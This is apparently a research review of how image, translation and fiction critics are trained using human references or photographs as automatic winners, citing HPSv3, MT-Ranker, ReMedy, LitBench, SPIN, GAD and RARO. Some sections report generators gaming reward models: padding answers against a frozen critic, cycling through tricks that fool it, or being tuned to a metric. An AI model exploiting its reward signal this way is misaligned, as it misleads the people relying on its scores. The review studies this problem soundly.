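Ma and colleagues report average agreement of 76.5% among HPDv3's annotators and 59.9% among HPDv2's. The HPDv2 figure can't be based on the measure Wu and colleagues used, because their lowest agreement for any two sources was 61.6%, and an average can't be below the lowest value in it.

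Filtering also makes agreement hard to interpret. Ma and colleagues describe a 90% agreement threshold, and they trained only on new pairs with a confidence of at least 0.95. One pair with an 8-to-1 vote had a confidence of 0.98, so confidence isn't simply the share of votes. The 76.5% average presumably includes pairs that failed the threshold, but Ma and colleagues don't explain how that average relates to the threshold.

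Any filter of this kind favours pairs with large quality gaps. Suppose a team keeps a pair only if at least eight of nine annotators agree. Under the Bradley-Terry model, about 83% of pairs pass if the better image wins 92% of the time, but only about 9% pass if it wins 62% of the time. The filtered data look much more consistent, even if the annotators are no better. The critic also gets few close pairs to learn from, as happened when Meta discarded near-ties for Llama 3. HPSv3's developers don't report its accuracy on close pairs separately.

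### How HPSv3 scores real images

HPSv3 often scores generated images above real photographs, so it has not simply learned to prefer photographs. In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) gathered 2,928 photographs that were deliberately blurred, grainy, badly exposed or otherwise unpolished. A language model wrote two captions for each, one that described the style and one that left it out. A generator made a clean image from the caption without the style, and HPSv3 scored both pictures against the caption that described it. The clean image scored 5.90 points higher on average, although only the photograph matched the described style.

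About 10,000 real paintings also scored low, averaging 5.86, which is below most modern generators. Munch's *The Scream* got 5.23, while polished generated images typically get 10 to 15.

HPSv3 trained on some real images, but its photographs came from the top tenth by attractiveness. A grainy snapshot or an abstract painting is therefore still unlike most of the real images it learned from, so Guo and colleagues' claim that real images aren't out-of-distribution for HPSv3 is only loosely true. A reference set can teach a critic about the kind of reference it contains and still leave it unreliable on others.

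The preference for polish also appears with generated images. Guo and colleagues tested pairs of them in which only one image had the unattractive style that the prompt requested. Given that prompt, HPSv3 chose the image with the requested style only 38.1% of the time, compared with 85.1% for PickScore and 76.2% for ImageReward. Guo and colleagues partly blame the filtering, since discarding pairs on which people disagree removes unconventional tastes. However, HPSv3 predicts what people generally prefer, which may not be the image that follows such a prompt most closely.

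Viewers don't always prefer photographs to generated images. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. Participants believed all the faces were generated, but half were photographs of real people. The researchers used the rankings to simulate tournaments between photographs and generated faces. When the generated faces were much more attractive, they finished about 124 Elo points ahead, equivalent to winning 67% of pairs. When the photographs showed somewhat more attractive faces, the result was nearly a tie. As with the HumanAct12 recordings, automatically counting the photographs as winners would have produced many wrong labels.

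Training on photographs didn't remove this taste from the critic. In two collections of real face photographs, HPSv3's scores correlated at 0.35 with how attractive people found the face. *Bias at the End of the Score* reports that image critics also consistently favour certain groups when pictures differ mainly in race or gender presentation. Photographs can give a critic better examples, but the labels still come from people with the same tastes.

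### When both images are flawed

In *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue that pairs of generated images make poor training data because both images can be bad. They show winning images from Pick-a-Pic that have mangled details or unnatural colours. The label only ranks the winner above the loser, so it doesn't show what a good image would look like. A generator trained on such pairs may learn to copy the winner's faults.

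They therefore trained generators with photographs as the winners, in two stages. Their generators are diffusion models, like the motion generator MDM. The score of an image is how much better the trained model predicts noise added to the image than a frozen copy of the original model does:

score(x) = ‖ε − ε_frozen(x)‖² − ‖ε − ε_trained(x)‖²,

where ε is the noise and the other two terms are the models' predictions of it.

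In the first stage, the model learns to score photographs above its own current samples. The photograph automatically wins each comparison, similar to adversarial training against references in text. Two features limit the harm that automatic winners can do. The samples improve as the model does, so the comparison gets harder. The loss also stops widening the gap once the photograph's score leads by 0.001, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss would keep widening it throughout training.

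In the second stage, the model trains with DPO on image pairs, each made from a single photograph. A program finds the most prominent part of the photograph, such as a face or an animal, and an inpainting model repaints that part from the caption. The original is used as the preferred image and the repainted copy as the rejected one.

The photographs came from HPDv3. Chen and colleagues started with 25,096, kept the more colourful ones, and dropped pairs in which the repainting had made little difference to PickScore. From the remaining 4,041 pairs, they took the 512 whose photographs had the highest PickScores. No annotator labelled these pairs, but PickScore was trained on people's choices between generated images, so human preferences still influenced the selection. The method didn't depend heavily on this selection, as it still improved the generator without it.

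The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a generator from 2022. PickScore and HPSv3 are the critics already described, and DeQA is an automatic measure of visual quality.

| Training | PickScore | HPSv3 | DeQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.65 | 5.98 | 3.70 |
| DPO on 851,000 pairs of generated images | 21.03 | 6.80 | 3.78 |
| First stage only | 20.87 | 6.83 | 3.75 |
| Second stage only | 20.74 | 6.11 | 3.93 |
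| Both stages, with photographs as winners | 21.04 | 7.33 | 3.96 |
| Both stages, with images from Pick-a-Pic as winners | 21.26 | 7.85 | 3.68 |
| Both stages, with popular generated images as winners | 21.57 | 8.67 | 4.01 |

With 512 photographs, the method matched or slightly beat DPO trained on 851,000 human-labelled pairs. At the stated batch size, the first stage compared each photograph with about 800 fresh samples, so the method saves human labels, not comparisons. The first stage also uses a different training objective.

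The first stage raised the preference scores more, and the second raised DeQA more. Chen and colleagues suspect that the second stage by itself did little to raise the preference scores because photographs are too unlike what the generator first produces.

The last row weakens the claim that real images are what matters. The popular images came from Civitai, a site where people share AI-generated pictures, and using them as winners gave better results than using photographs on all six reported measures. Careful selection may therefore matter more than whether an image is real. But most of these measures come from critics trained mainly on generated images, which may give higher scores to images that look generated. A comparison by people would have helped, but the team's user study didn't include the Civitai version.

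That study used a newer generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Eighteen people compared images for 60 prompts and generally preferred the version trained with photographs to both the original model and one trained with DPO on generated pairs. The benefit extended to anime and concept art, where the version trained with photographs beat the original model on 11 of 15 prompts in each style. Against the DPO version, it won 9 of 15 for anime and 10 of 15 for concept art, too few wins to rule out chance.

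Like the safety experiments, these results are about generators, not separate critics.

### Damaging a photograph to control the gap

Repainting part of a photograph keeps the reference in the comparison while making the two images much more alike. They share the same background, layout and lighting, so a critic can't use those features to tell which one is the original. A designer can also widen the quality gap by repainting a larger region or using a weaker inpainting model, or narrow it by doing the opposite. A series of increasingly damaged copies would resemble the chain of intermediate data sets that Rhodes and colleagues used to estimate density ratios.

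Repainting only part of a photograph weakens the source cue but doesn't remove it. In the earlier example with one weight for quality and one for the source, a photograph and a generated image differ by 1 in the cue. If the repainted region covers a fifth of the picture, the difference is about 0.2. The critic then needs a source weight of about 23, instead of 4.6, to give the photograph a 99% chance of winning from the cue alone. Reaching that weight takes longer, and until then the critic can keep learning about quality from its errors. But the original still wins every pair, so the cue still predicts the label perfectly, and a critic trained for long enough could end up with an even larger source weight than before.

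Having people judge the pairs would fix this, because a strong inpainting model will sometimes produce a region that looks at least as good as the original, and a person could then choose the inpainted version.

Chen and colleagues' results don't show that controlling the gap helped. When they replaced the repainted copy with a new image generated from the caption, the trained generator's HPSv3 score fell from 7.33 to 7.09, but its PickScore and DeQA scores rose slightly. Two stronger inpainting models, which ought to narrow the gap, gave HPSv3 scores of 7.16 and 7.20. The first stage had already trained the generator on photographs against complete generated images, so the choice of rejected image in the second stage may have had little further effect.

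### PrefGen and its two benchmarks

A critic's measured accuracy can also vary widely depending on who supplied the labels. Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PrefGen*, trained a preference model called PrefDisc that takes several images a user liked or disliked and predicts whether the user would like a new one. It was right 98.67% of the time on the team's own benchmark, PrefBench, but only 53.13% of the time on choices from Pick-a-Pic, where guessing would score 50%.

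The users in PrefBench are simulated. The team gave each one about fifty liked and disliked attributes, such as pastel colours or woodcut prints, and generated images with some of those attributes in the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, then labelled the images according to the user's list. A critic can do well by spotting attributes the designers put there. Human experts scored 98.67%, so the benchmark measures whether a critic can recognise clear differences in style.

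The Pick-a-Pic labels come from people choosing between generated images, and their reasons may not be visible in their earlier choices. Human experts reached only 57.61% on this task. PickScore's 70.5% on Pick-a-Pic isn't comparable with that figure, because it comes from a test of which image suited the prompt, with partial credit for ties.

PrefDisc's low score on Pick-a-Pic probably has more to do with the difficulty of predicting a person's next choice from a few past ones than with training on obvious differences instead of fine ones. A version trained only on Pick-a-Pic did no better there, at 51.89%, and its score on PrefBench fell to 53.68%.

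Mo and colleagues also tested PrefDisc on photographs and sketches, although it had trained only on generated images. PickScore labelled the preferred image in each pair, and PrefDisc chose the same one in 91 of 120 pairs (75.8%). They present this as evidence that PrefDisc generalises to real images, but PickScore also learned from generated images, so the two critics could share the same mistakes about photographs. MotionCritic's test on recordings used human judges, which makes it a better test of how a critic handles real data.

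## Translation and fiction: critics tested on human writing

Critics of machine output have been used to score human work longest in translation, with mixed results. In 2020, critics' scores matched expert judgement much less well when the test included human translations. By 2025, human translations no longer reliably beat machine translations, so labelling them winners in advance would have produced many wrong labels. Even so, the critic MT-Ranker ranked machine translations more accurately when its training included pairs in which the human translation was always labelled the winner. Fiction critics have been tested in the other direction, learning from human-written stories and then judging machine-written ones.

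### How WMT tests translation critics

Translation researchers call their critics metrics. Older metrics such as BLEU count the word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference. Learned metrics such as COMET-22 are trained on people's ratings of earlier systems' translations. Some of these, called reference-free, take only the source text and its translation as input, while others also take a reference. Metrics use references only for comparison, if they use them at all, and normally don't score human translations.

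The yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has metrics score human translations as if one more system had produced them. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes how professional annotators rated the output of 60 translation systems. In most language pairs, they marked each error and then gave a score from 0 to 100. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) used those ratings to test 48 metrics.

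They measured accuracy at two levels. At the system level, a metric does well if it ranks whole systems in the same order as the annotators, with about as much confidence in each ranking as their scores support. At the segment level, it does well if it correctly orders different translations of the same passage. GPT-4.1, given only a prompt, had the highest system-level accuracy at 0.849 but reached only 0.489 on segments. YiSi-1, which measures how close a translation is in meaning to the reference, had the highest segment-level accuracy at 0.558 and scored 0.791 on systems.

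These overall scores barely measure how well a metric judges human translations. About 20 machine systems competed in each language pair, so adding one human translation gives about 210 comparisons, of which only about 20 involve the human. A metric could get all of those wrong and still get about 90% of the comparisons right.

### Where human translations ranked

In 2020, experts found far fewer errors in human translations than in machine translations. *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation* (2022) lists their scores on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 25. From English to German, three human translations scored 0.75, 0.91 and 1.41, and seven machine systems scored between 2.02 and 2.99. From Chinese to English, two human translations scored 3.43 and 3.62, and the best machine system scored 5.03. In both language pairs, the gap between the best human translation and the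 best machine system was larger than the gap between the best and worst machine systems.

The metrics of the time didn't reproduce that lead. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) reports that their average correlation with expert scores dropped sharply when human translations were added to the machine outputs. This drop would be expected if training on comparisons among machine outputs doesn't determine the weight of a source cue. But several of the metrics, including BLEU, weren't trained, and they have the simpler problem that a good human translation may lose points for wording that differs from the reference.

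By 2025 human translations led in only some language pairs. The human translation ranked first alone in five pairs, including English into Egyptian Arabic, Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese. It placed between 9th and 11th of 19 for English to Russian, between 11th and 13th of 19 for English to Chinese, and between 9th and 12th of 21 for Czech to German. Professional translators had written all these references from scratch. If a developer had always labelled the human translation as better, roughly half the labels in the last three pairs would have been wrong, at least when judged by each system's average. In OpenAI's early work on summaries, labellers also often preferred a model's summary to the human reference.

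To test how weaker references affect metrics, Lavie and colleagues compared each metric's system-level score in the five language pairs with the best references to its score in the three with the worst. Five metrics that measure similarity to the reference, including BLEU and YiSi-1, scored 0.14 to 0.16 lower where references were poor, because similarity to a mediocre reference is not a sign of quality.

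Ten reference-free metrics scored 0.11 to 0.20 higher in those same three language pairs. They may underrate human translations, which would lower their scores more where the human translation is best. This can't fully explain the gap, because only about a tenth of the comparisons include the human translation. Half of the ten are also small general-purpose models, which are probably better at Russian and Chinese than at Estonian and Icelandic. GPT-4.1, also used without a reference, scored 0.03 lower in those pairs. These averages don't isolate the human translation, so they can't show whether today's metrics rank it where annotators do.

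### Close systems and broken translations

Metrics are least useful when two systems are close. Lavie and colleagues estimated that one system must lead by 3.0 points on BLEU, or 6.1 on GPT-4.1's scores, for there to be an 80% chance that annotators' scores also show a statistically significant difference. Yet leads of only 0.87 and 1.5 points, respectively, are usually statistically significant in the metrics' own scores. When the lead is between 1.5 and 6.1 points, GPT-4.1 may consistently score one system higher when people can't reliably tell the two apart.

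Even these figures come from fairly distinct translations, because annotators rated only the half of the passages that the systems translated most differently. According to *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a family of translation models, the 2026 contest uses a segment-level measure based on the differences between scores, so the size of the gap between scores now counts as well as their order.

Some of the translation systems in the public contest had been tuned to score well on particular metrics. When Lavie and colleagues left out systems that might have been tuned this way, COMET-22's system-level score rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while the scores of BLEU and GPT-4.1 barely changed. This is the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues studied in the laboratory.

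The organisers also included a control metric that uses only the translation, not the source text, so it can't check whether the meaning is right. It scored 0.572 at the system level, ahead of COMETKiwi-22, a reference-free learned metric that uses both and scored 0.526. Apparently fluency and style alone are enough to rank systems moderately well, so a high system-level score doesn't prove that a metric has learned to detect mistranslation.

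Lavie and colleagues also tested how well each metric could flag very bad translations. In some language pairs, annotators gave many translations less than 10 points out of 100, often because a system had used the wrong language, dialect or script. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of these failures that a metric flagged with the share of its flags that were correct. The researchers set each metric's threshold to the value that worked best for it in hindsight.

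| Judge | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second human annotator | 98% | 78% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 39% | 74% |
| Claude 4 | 77% | 61% | 73% |
| MetricX-25 (trained on ratings) | 77% | 37% | 49% |
| Control that sees only the source text | 76% | 18% | 8% |

In Egyptian Arabic, two of the three metrics did barely better than a control that had no access to the translation. Failures were so common that predicting one every time gives a high F1 score.

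### MT-Ranker: human translations as automatic winners

*MT-Ranker* (Moosa, Zhang and Yin, 2024) trains a critic that reads a source text with two translations and predicts which is better. The training has three stages and uses no human ratings of translations.

1. The critic reads a statement in one language and two statements in another, and learns to prefer the one that follows from the first.
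2. It reads a human reference and a machine translation of the same text. The reference always wins.
3. It trains on two further kinds of pair. One kind has two machine translations, and an automatic measure of similarity to the reference picks the winner. The other has a reference and a damaged copy of it, which the team made by deleting words, replacing them, or translating the text into French and back.

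The team added the third stage because a reference can be much better than a machine translation, so the second stage doesn't cover the full range of quality. MotionCritic's developers had the same worry about recordings and left them out. Moosa and colleagues kept the references and added other pairs.

They then removed each stage in turn and tested a mid-sized version of the critic on machine translations from WMT's 2020 contest. Accuracy fell most without the third stage, which supports the view that reference-versus-sample pairs are not enough. But it also fell without the second stage, so training on pairs in which the human translation always wins had made this critic better at ranking machine translations. That is the opposite of what one would expect from the argument against references. Perhaps the third stage corrected any tendency the second had taught to judge a translation by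 whether a human wrote it.

The test kept only pairs whose human ratings were at least 25 points apart on a 100-point scale, so it doesn't measure fine distinctions. The critic may also have trained on some of the test translations, though without their human ratings, because the second stage used WMT data from 2017 to 2020.

The largest version ranked about 61% of the 2020 pairs correctly for translations into English and 76% for translations out of English. The best competing learned critics, which were trained on human ratings, ranked about 59% and 74% correctly. When Moosa and colleagues trained their critic further on pairs rated by people, it improved on every benchmark, so the automatic labels had missed some of what people care about.

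### ReMedy: a reward model for translation

Tan and Monz (2025) trained ReMedy, a Bradley-Terry reward model, on human judgements from WMT. They paired translations of the same source text whenever the ratings differed by at least 25 points out of 100 for crowd workers, or by at least 0.1 on a 25-point scale for experts. The experts' threshold was lower because they record even small punctuation errors. The training data therefore included close pairs only where the labels were most reliable. ReMedy scores one translation at a time, using a reference if one is available, whereas MT-Ranker must compare translations in pairs.

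The loss includes a margin, as Llama 2's did, equal to the difference between the two human ratings. Tan and Monz also penalised scores above 3 or below −3. Without the penalty and the margin, scores drifted up to an average of 17, and the critic ordered 79.6% of system pairs correctly in WMT's 2022 data. The penalty alone raised this to 90.9%. The scores probably drifted because nothing in the loss kept their average in place. Tan and Monz say instead that raising all the scores reduces the loss, but the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding the margin raised accuracy on segments by 0.3 points and lowered it on systems by 1.1.

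ReMedy also provides some evidence on whether to train on comparisons or ratings. With the same half-billion-parameter base network, it ordered 85.8% of system pairs correctly, compared with 82.8% for a version of COMET-22 trained to predict ratings directly. On segments, the figures were 55.4% and 54.5%. A 9-billion-parameter version of ReMedy reached 91.2% on system pairs and 58.9% on segments. Without references, it scored 89.4% and 57.8%, a drop of less than 2 points on each measure.

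In one experiment, Tan and Monz used ReMedy to score a human reference translation of each source text alongside translations by GPT-4 and ALMA-13B. They then trained ALMA-13B on the resulting preferences. The new model slightly outscored one trained with another critic, XCOMET, on all five metrics they checked, including XCOMET itself. But no people compared the translations, and the paper doesn't report how often ReMedy scored the human reference highest.

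Both critics have been tested on ACES, which pairs correct translations with faulty ones. A score of 1 means the critic always preferred the correct translation, and −1 means it never did. The figures are from Tan and Monz, and the last row is a weighted sum over ten types of error.

| Type of error | MT-Ranker | ReMedy without reference | ReMedy with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
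| Addition | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Mistranslation | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Real-world knowledge | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Wrong language | −0.53 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| Weighted total | 18.46 | 18.93 | 19.90 |

MT-Ranker detected nearly every omission, probably because so many of its training pairs matched a reference with a copy that had words missing. Damaged references can evidently train a critic to detect the kind of damage the designer chose. None of the artificial pairs imitated translation into the wrong language, and MT-Ranker ranked the faulty version higher about three times in four on that error. ReMedy's better results on knowledge and mistranslation may be due as much to its larger and newer network as to its human labels.

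### Very poor and very good translations

Contest entries are mostly competent, so they don't test a metric on the full range of quality. The Metric Score Landscape Challenge, first run in 2023, adds weaker translations. Its designers saved copies of a translation system at successive points in its training, from nearly useless to moderately good, and a sound metric should score later copies higher. Tan and Monz report that ReMedy separated the English-German copies more clearly than XCOMET and MetricX, two metrics trained on ratings, but they show only a plot of the scores and no accuracy figure. Moosa and colleagues didn't run this test, and MT-Ranker would need a different version of it because it doesn't score single translations. Lavie and colleagues report that challenge sets still exposed weaknesses in metrics in 2025, including unstable scores on low-quality translations and a tendency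 to reward fluent text with the wrong meaning.

ReMedy's scores bunch together at the top of the range. Most translations by the strong English-German systems of 2022 scored between 4 and 6, even though training had penalised anything above 3. Tan and Monz spread the scores out by converting them to a scale from 0 to 1 with a stretched sigmoid. Scores of 4.09 and 5.00 become 0.91 and 0.94, whereas an ordinary sigmoid would give 0.984 and 0.993. This makes the gap easier to see but can't change which of two translations scores higher, so it doesn't help the critic tell a good translation from an excellent one.

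### From human stories to machine-written ones

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) trained critics entirely on human writing. The stories come from a Reddit forum where members respond to writing prompts and readers upvote the stories they like. Each pair has two stories for the same prompt, and the one with more upvotes is treated as the better one. Every story is therefore what other fields would call a reference.

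Upvotes depend on more than quality. Stories posted earlier have more time to collect them, so the team kept a pair only if the winner was posted later. The winner was the longer story in 65% of the remaining pairs, so the team removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing. All the test stories were posted after the training stories.

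The filtering mattered more than the amount of data. A small critic trained on 395,000 pairs that were not controlled for posting time levelled off at 65% accuracy on the test set. Another, trained on 1.03 million pairs controlled for posting time but not length, levelled off at 70% and usually preferred the longer story. Both did worse than the same network trained on the much smaller filtered set. An irrelevant cue can evidently mislead a critic even when people wrote both stories, but a designer who knows about the cue can balance it in the training pairs.

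The best reward model, built on Llama 8B, agreed with the upvotes on 78% of test pairs. The best untrained judge at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%, and small open models reached 56% to 60%. A judge trained to answer with a single letter also reached 78%, but one trained to write out its reasoning first reached only 72%. With 2,480 pairs, the 5-point lead over Claude is unlikely to be chance, though *EnGRICH* (2026), which later used the same test set, notes that some of its comparisons are repeated. The labels also limit how high any critic could score, because a story with 14 upvotes counts as better than one with 10, and that difference could easily be luck.

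To test whether their critic, a reward model trained only on human writing, also worked on machine-written fiction, Fein and colleagues used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o to generate 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. After the critic scored every story, 46 crowd workers compared the highest- and lowest-scoring ones for each prompt, with 10 to 13 people judging each pair. The researchers report that readers' choices consistently agreed with the critic's.

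The study doesn't show that the critic can make fine distinctions, however, because the best and worst of 64 stories are very far apart. If a critic's scores had a correlation of only 0.3 with what readers like, and both followed a bell curve, it would rank about 60% of random pairs correctly, but about 85% of pairs made up of its own highest- and lowest-scoring stories out of 64. Random pairs of stories from one model would have been a stricter test, and closer to the comparisons a critic makes when training a generator. Because the study used two generators, the critic and the readers may also simply have shared a preference for one model's style.

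Neither the training data nor the reader study paired a human-written story with a machine-written one, so it is unknown how much weight the critic gives to signs of human authorship.

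## Critics trained to tell reference answers from model answers

Several methods train a critic on pairs in which the reference always beats the model's answer, as the argument against references warns against doing, and still produce better generators. They work mainly because the critic keeps training on fresh samples, so the comparisons get harder as the generator improves. Training on old samples too, allowing ties and adding a later stage of human ranking can also help. A critic that is trained on references once and then kept fixed can quickly push the generator toward worse answers.

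### The adversarial loop

The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. With a language model, each round has three steps.

1. The generator answers a batch of prompts, and each answer forms a pair with the reference for the same prompt. The critic trains on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, and the reference always wins.
2. The critic scores the generator's answers, and reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.
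3. The updated generator writes new answers, and the critic trains again on the new pairs.

When a critic is trained to prefer reference answers to model answers, the best-fitting score is the log-ratio that Pukdee and colleagues derived. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* that this score changes in every round of the training loop, because the generator that produces the losing answers changes. Suppose that 80% of the references have headings and only 20% of the generator's answers do. Having headings then raises an answer's score by log 16, or 2.77 points. The table shows how this difference changes as the generator uses headings more often.

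| Generator's answers with headings | Points that headings add to the score | How often the critic can pick out the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.77 | 80% |
| 50% | 1.39 | 65% |
| 80% | 0 | 50% |
| 95% | −1.56 | 58% |

Once the generator uses headings as often as the references do, headings no longer help the critic tell the two apart, and it must rely on some other difference, probably a subtler one. If the generator uses headings more often than the references do, the retrained critic lowers the scores of answers that have them. A fixed critic would keep adding 2.77 points for headings, and the generator would end up putting them in nearly every answer.

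In the earlier example with one weight for quality and one for the source, the source weight grew without limit because the training pairs never changed. Here the generator can remove a cue by imitating it. But the loop rewards similarity to the references, so it improves quality only to the extent that the references are better, and the generator also copies their flaws.

### SPIN

An early version for language models, called SPIN, needs no separate critic. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, train a new copy of the model to prefer the reference answer y to the old copy's answer y′. The loss is

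−log σ( λ log[π_new(y|x) / π_old(y|x)] − λ log[π_new(y′|x) / π_old(y′|x)] ).

This is the DPO loss, with the previous round's model as the starting point. The new copy acts as the critic, scoring each answer by λ times the change in its log-probability. In the next round, it becomes the generator and writes the losing answers.

Chen and colleagues prove that training has a natural stopping point, which it reaches when the old copy matches the references. Then y and y′ come from the same distribution, and no score can separate them. The lowest possible loss is log 2, and the new copy reaches it by staying the same as the old one. Chen and colleagues also prove that a round trained to its optimum follows the formula given earlier for DPO with winners from a single source, with λ in place of β. With λ = 1, the model would match the references after one round. With λ = 2, each round would halve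 the remaining gap between the model's log-odds and the references' for any two answers. With λ below 0.5, each round would overshoot by more than the original gap, so repeated rounds would make things worse. Real training stops short of the optimum, but the formula is consistent with the paper's remark that a larger λ makes training more stable near the end.

The experiments started from zephyr-7b-sft-full, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on the reference answers, and used 50,000 prompts from the same data. Over four rounds, the model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points, the second 1.32, and the last two about 1 point together, as expected if fewer differences remained to learn. Two more epochs of ordinary fine-tuning on reference answers added at most 1 point. DPO on 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4 did about as well as SPIN's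 first round.

The SPIN paper describes the references as human, but OpenAI's models produced the dialogues. SPIN's first round therefore used much the same kind of pair that did so badly in safety training, with a stronger model's answer always labeled as the better one. Fresh samples can't explain why SPIN did better, because the first round had none. The starting model had already been trained on the references, which may have helped by narrowing the gap between its answers and the references. General benchmarks may also be less demanding than safety tests.

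### A retrained critic and a fixed one

Distillation trains a small model, the student, on the answers of a larger one, the teacher. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the adversarial loop to teachers whose developers release only their text, not their probabilities. In its method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), the critic starts as a copy of the student with an added layer that outputs a score. The student writes eight answers to each prompt, and GAD pairs each one with the teacher's answer.

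The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, and the 200,000 prompts came from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The student first trained for one epoch on the teacher's answers, while the critic trained to tell the student's answers from the teacher's. Two epochs of the loop followed. GPT-4o then scored the students' answers to 500 held-out prompts. The teacher's answers to the same prompts scored 51.7 and averaged 329 tokens.

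| Student | Score before | Imitation only | GAD | Tokens per answer before | Tokens with GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 339 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 345 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 322 | 439 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 334 | 372 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 329 | 395 |

GAD beat imitation for every student, and the largest student slightly outscored its teacher. On three other sets of prompts, imitation raised scores only a little or even lowered them, while GAD still improved them. Human evaluators preferred GAD's answers more than half the time in almost every comparison.

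All five students ended up writing longer answers than the teacher. GPT-4o was instructed to consider the level of detail, so some of the gain may be a reward for length. The extra length is also odd in theory, because a well-trained critic should have learned to associate it with the student and score it lower. The loop evidently doesn't remove every difference between the student's answers and the teacher's.

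To test whether retraining matters, Chi and colleagues first trained a student by imitation and froze it. They trained a critic on that student's answers for two epochs, then used the critic, unchanged, to train the student. After about 300 steps, the student wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens, roughly four times the teacher's average. Answers didn't grow out of control when the critic kept training. This fits the prediction from the headings example, with length in place of headings. It doesn't show that using references caused the growth, though, because Gao and colleagues found that generators also exploit fixed critics trained on pairs of model outputs.

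Two other experiments give some support to the argument against references. Skipping the imitation stage lowered the 7-billion-parameter student's final score from 50.8 to 49.7, and Chi and colleagues suggest that the critic could tell the two sources apart too easily at the start. The student still scored higher than one trained by imitation alone, which reached 49.2, so the large gap reduced the critic's benefit but did not remove it. The lower score could also reflect less direct training on the teacher's answers. A 3-billion-parameter student scored 47.8 when trained with a 7-billion-parameter critic, compared with 48.9 with a critic of its own size. A stronger critic may learn sooner which features reveal an answer's source, but differences this small could also be due to chance.

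### Why the critic needs old samples too

A critic that trains only on the latest samples can forget what it learned from earlier ones. Ma and colleagues give the example of a student that invents facts and then, after an update, refuses to answer instead. The new training pairs contain refusals but no invented facts, so the student may be able to go back to inventing facts without getting a lower score from the critic.

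Their remedy is to fill half of each critic batch with pairs from earlier rounds, while the student still trains only on its fresh answers. This also makes the scores fluctuate less, but they no longer describe the current student exactly. In the headings example, if earlier versions of the student used headings half the time, the mixture lowers the value of headings from 2.77 points to 2.01. Ma and colleagues prove that the mixture gives more accurate rewards if it reduces random error by more than the bias it adds.

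The test used GAD's published teacher answers and two students, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. With the same amount of critic training, the old pairs raised the students' results by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points. The critic's accuracy on fresh pairs fell below 50% once during training instead of six times. Below 50%, the critic scores the student above the teacher more often than not, perhaps because the student has found a trick that the critic has forgotten or never seen.

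### RARO and the option of a tie

As a student approaches its references, the critic gives the student's answers nearly equal scores, and the remaining differences are mostly noise. GAD subtracts the average score of the eight answers from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the scores. Scores that run from 1.00 to 1.02 can therefore change the student as much as scores that run from 1 to 3.

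*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduces RARO, a method for tasks that have plenty of expert answers but no program that can check new ones. The critic is a language model that reads the question, the expert's answer and the generator's answer, reasons in writing, and then picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The same network serves as the generator.

On the two mathematical tasks, the critic's reward is 1 for picking the expert, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for picking the generator. The critic therefore does best to declare a tie whenever its chance of picking the expert is below 55%, so the reward discourages guessing on weak cues. The generator's reward is 1 if the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie.

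The table compares RARO with imitation of the same expert answers and with reinforcement learning that uses an automatic checker. The Countdown task is to combine four numbers to make 24, and GPT-5 supplied the expert answers. DeepMath is a set of math problems with known answers. The poetry references are about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation, and GPT-5 judged how often a generated poem beat the original.

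| Task and size of Qwen2.5 model | Before training | Imitation | RARO | Automatic checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6% | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7B | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | none |

Poetry is the only one of these tasks with large amounts of human writing as references, and it has by far the most room for cues that reveal an answer's source. Cai and colleagues discarded DeepMath's worked solutions, so the critic may be comparing expressions as short as "y = x". The mathematics results therefore provide little evidence of what happens when references have a recognisable style.

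Old pairs also helped in RARO, which draws half of the critic's pairs from earlier rounds. Without them, the generator cycled through a set of tricks that fooled the critic, until the critic called everything a tie, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's DeepMath score fell from 41.3% to 35.4%. Removing the tie option lowered the score from 41.3% to 38.6%. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the benefit of old pairs is probably real, but the benefit of ties could be chance.

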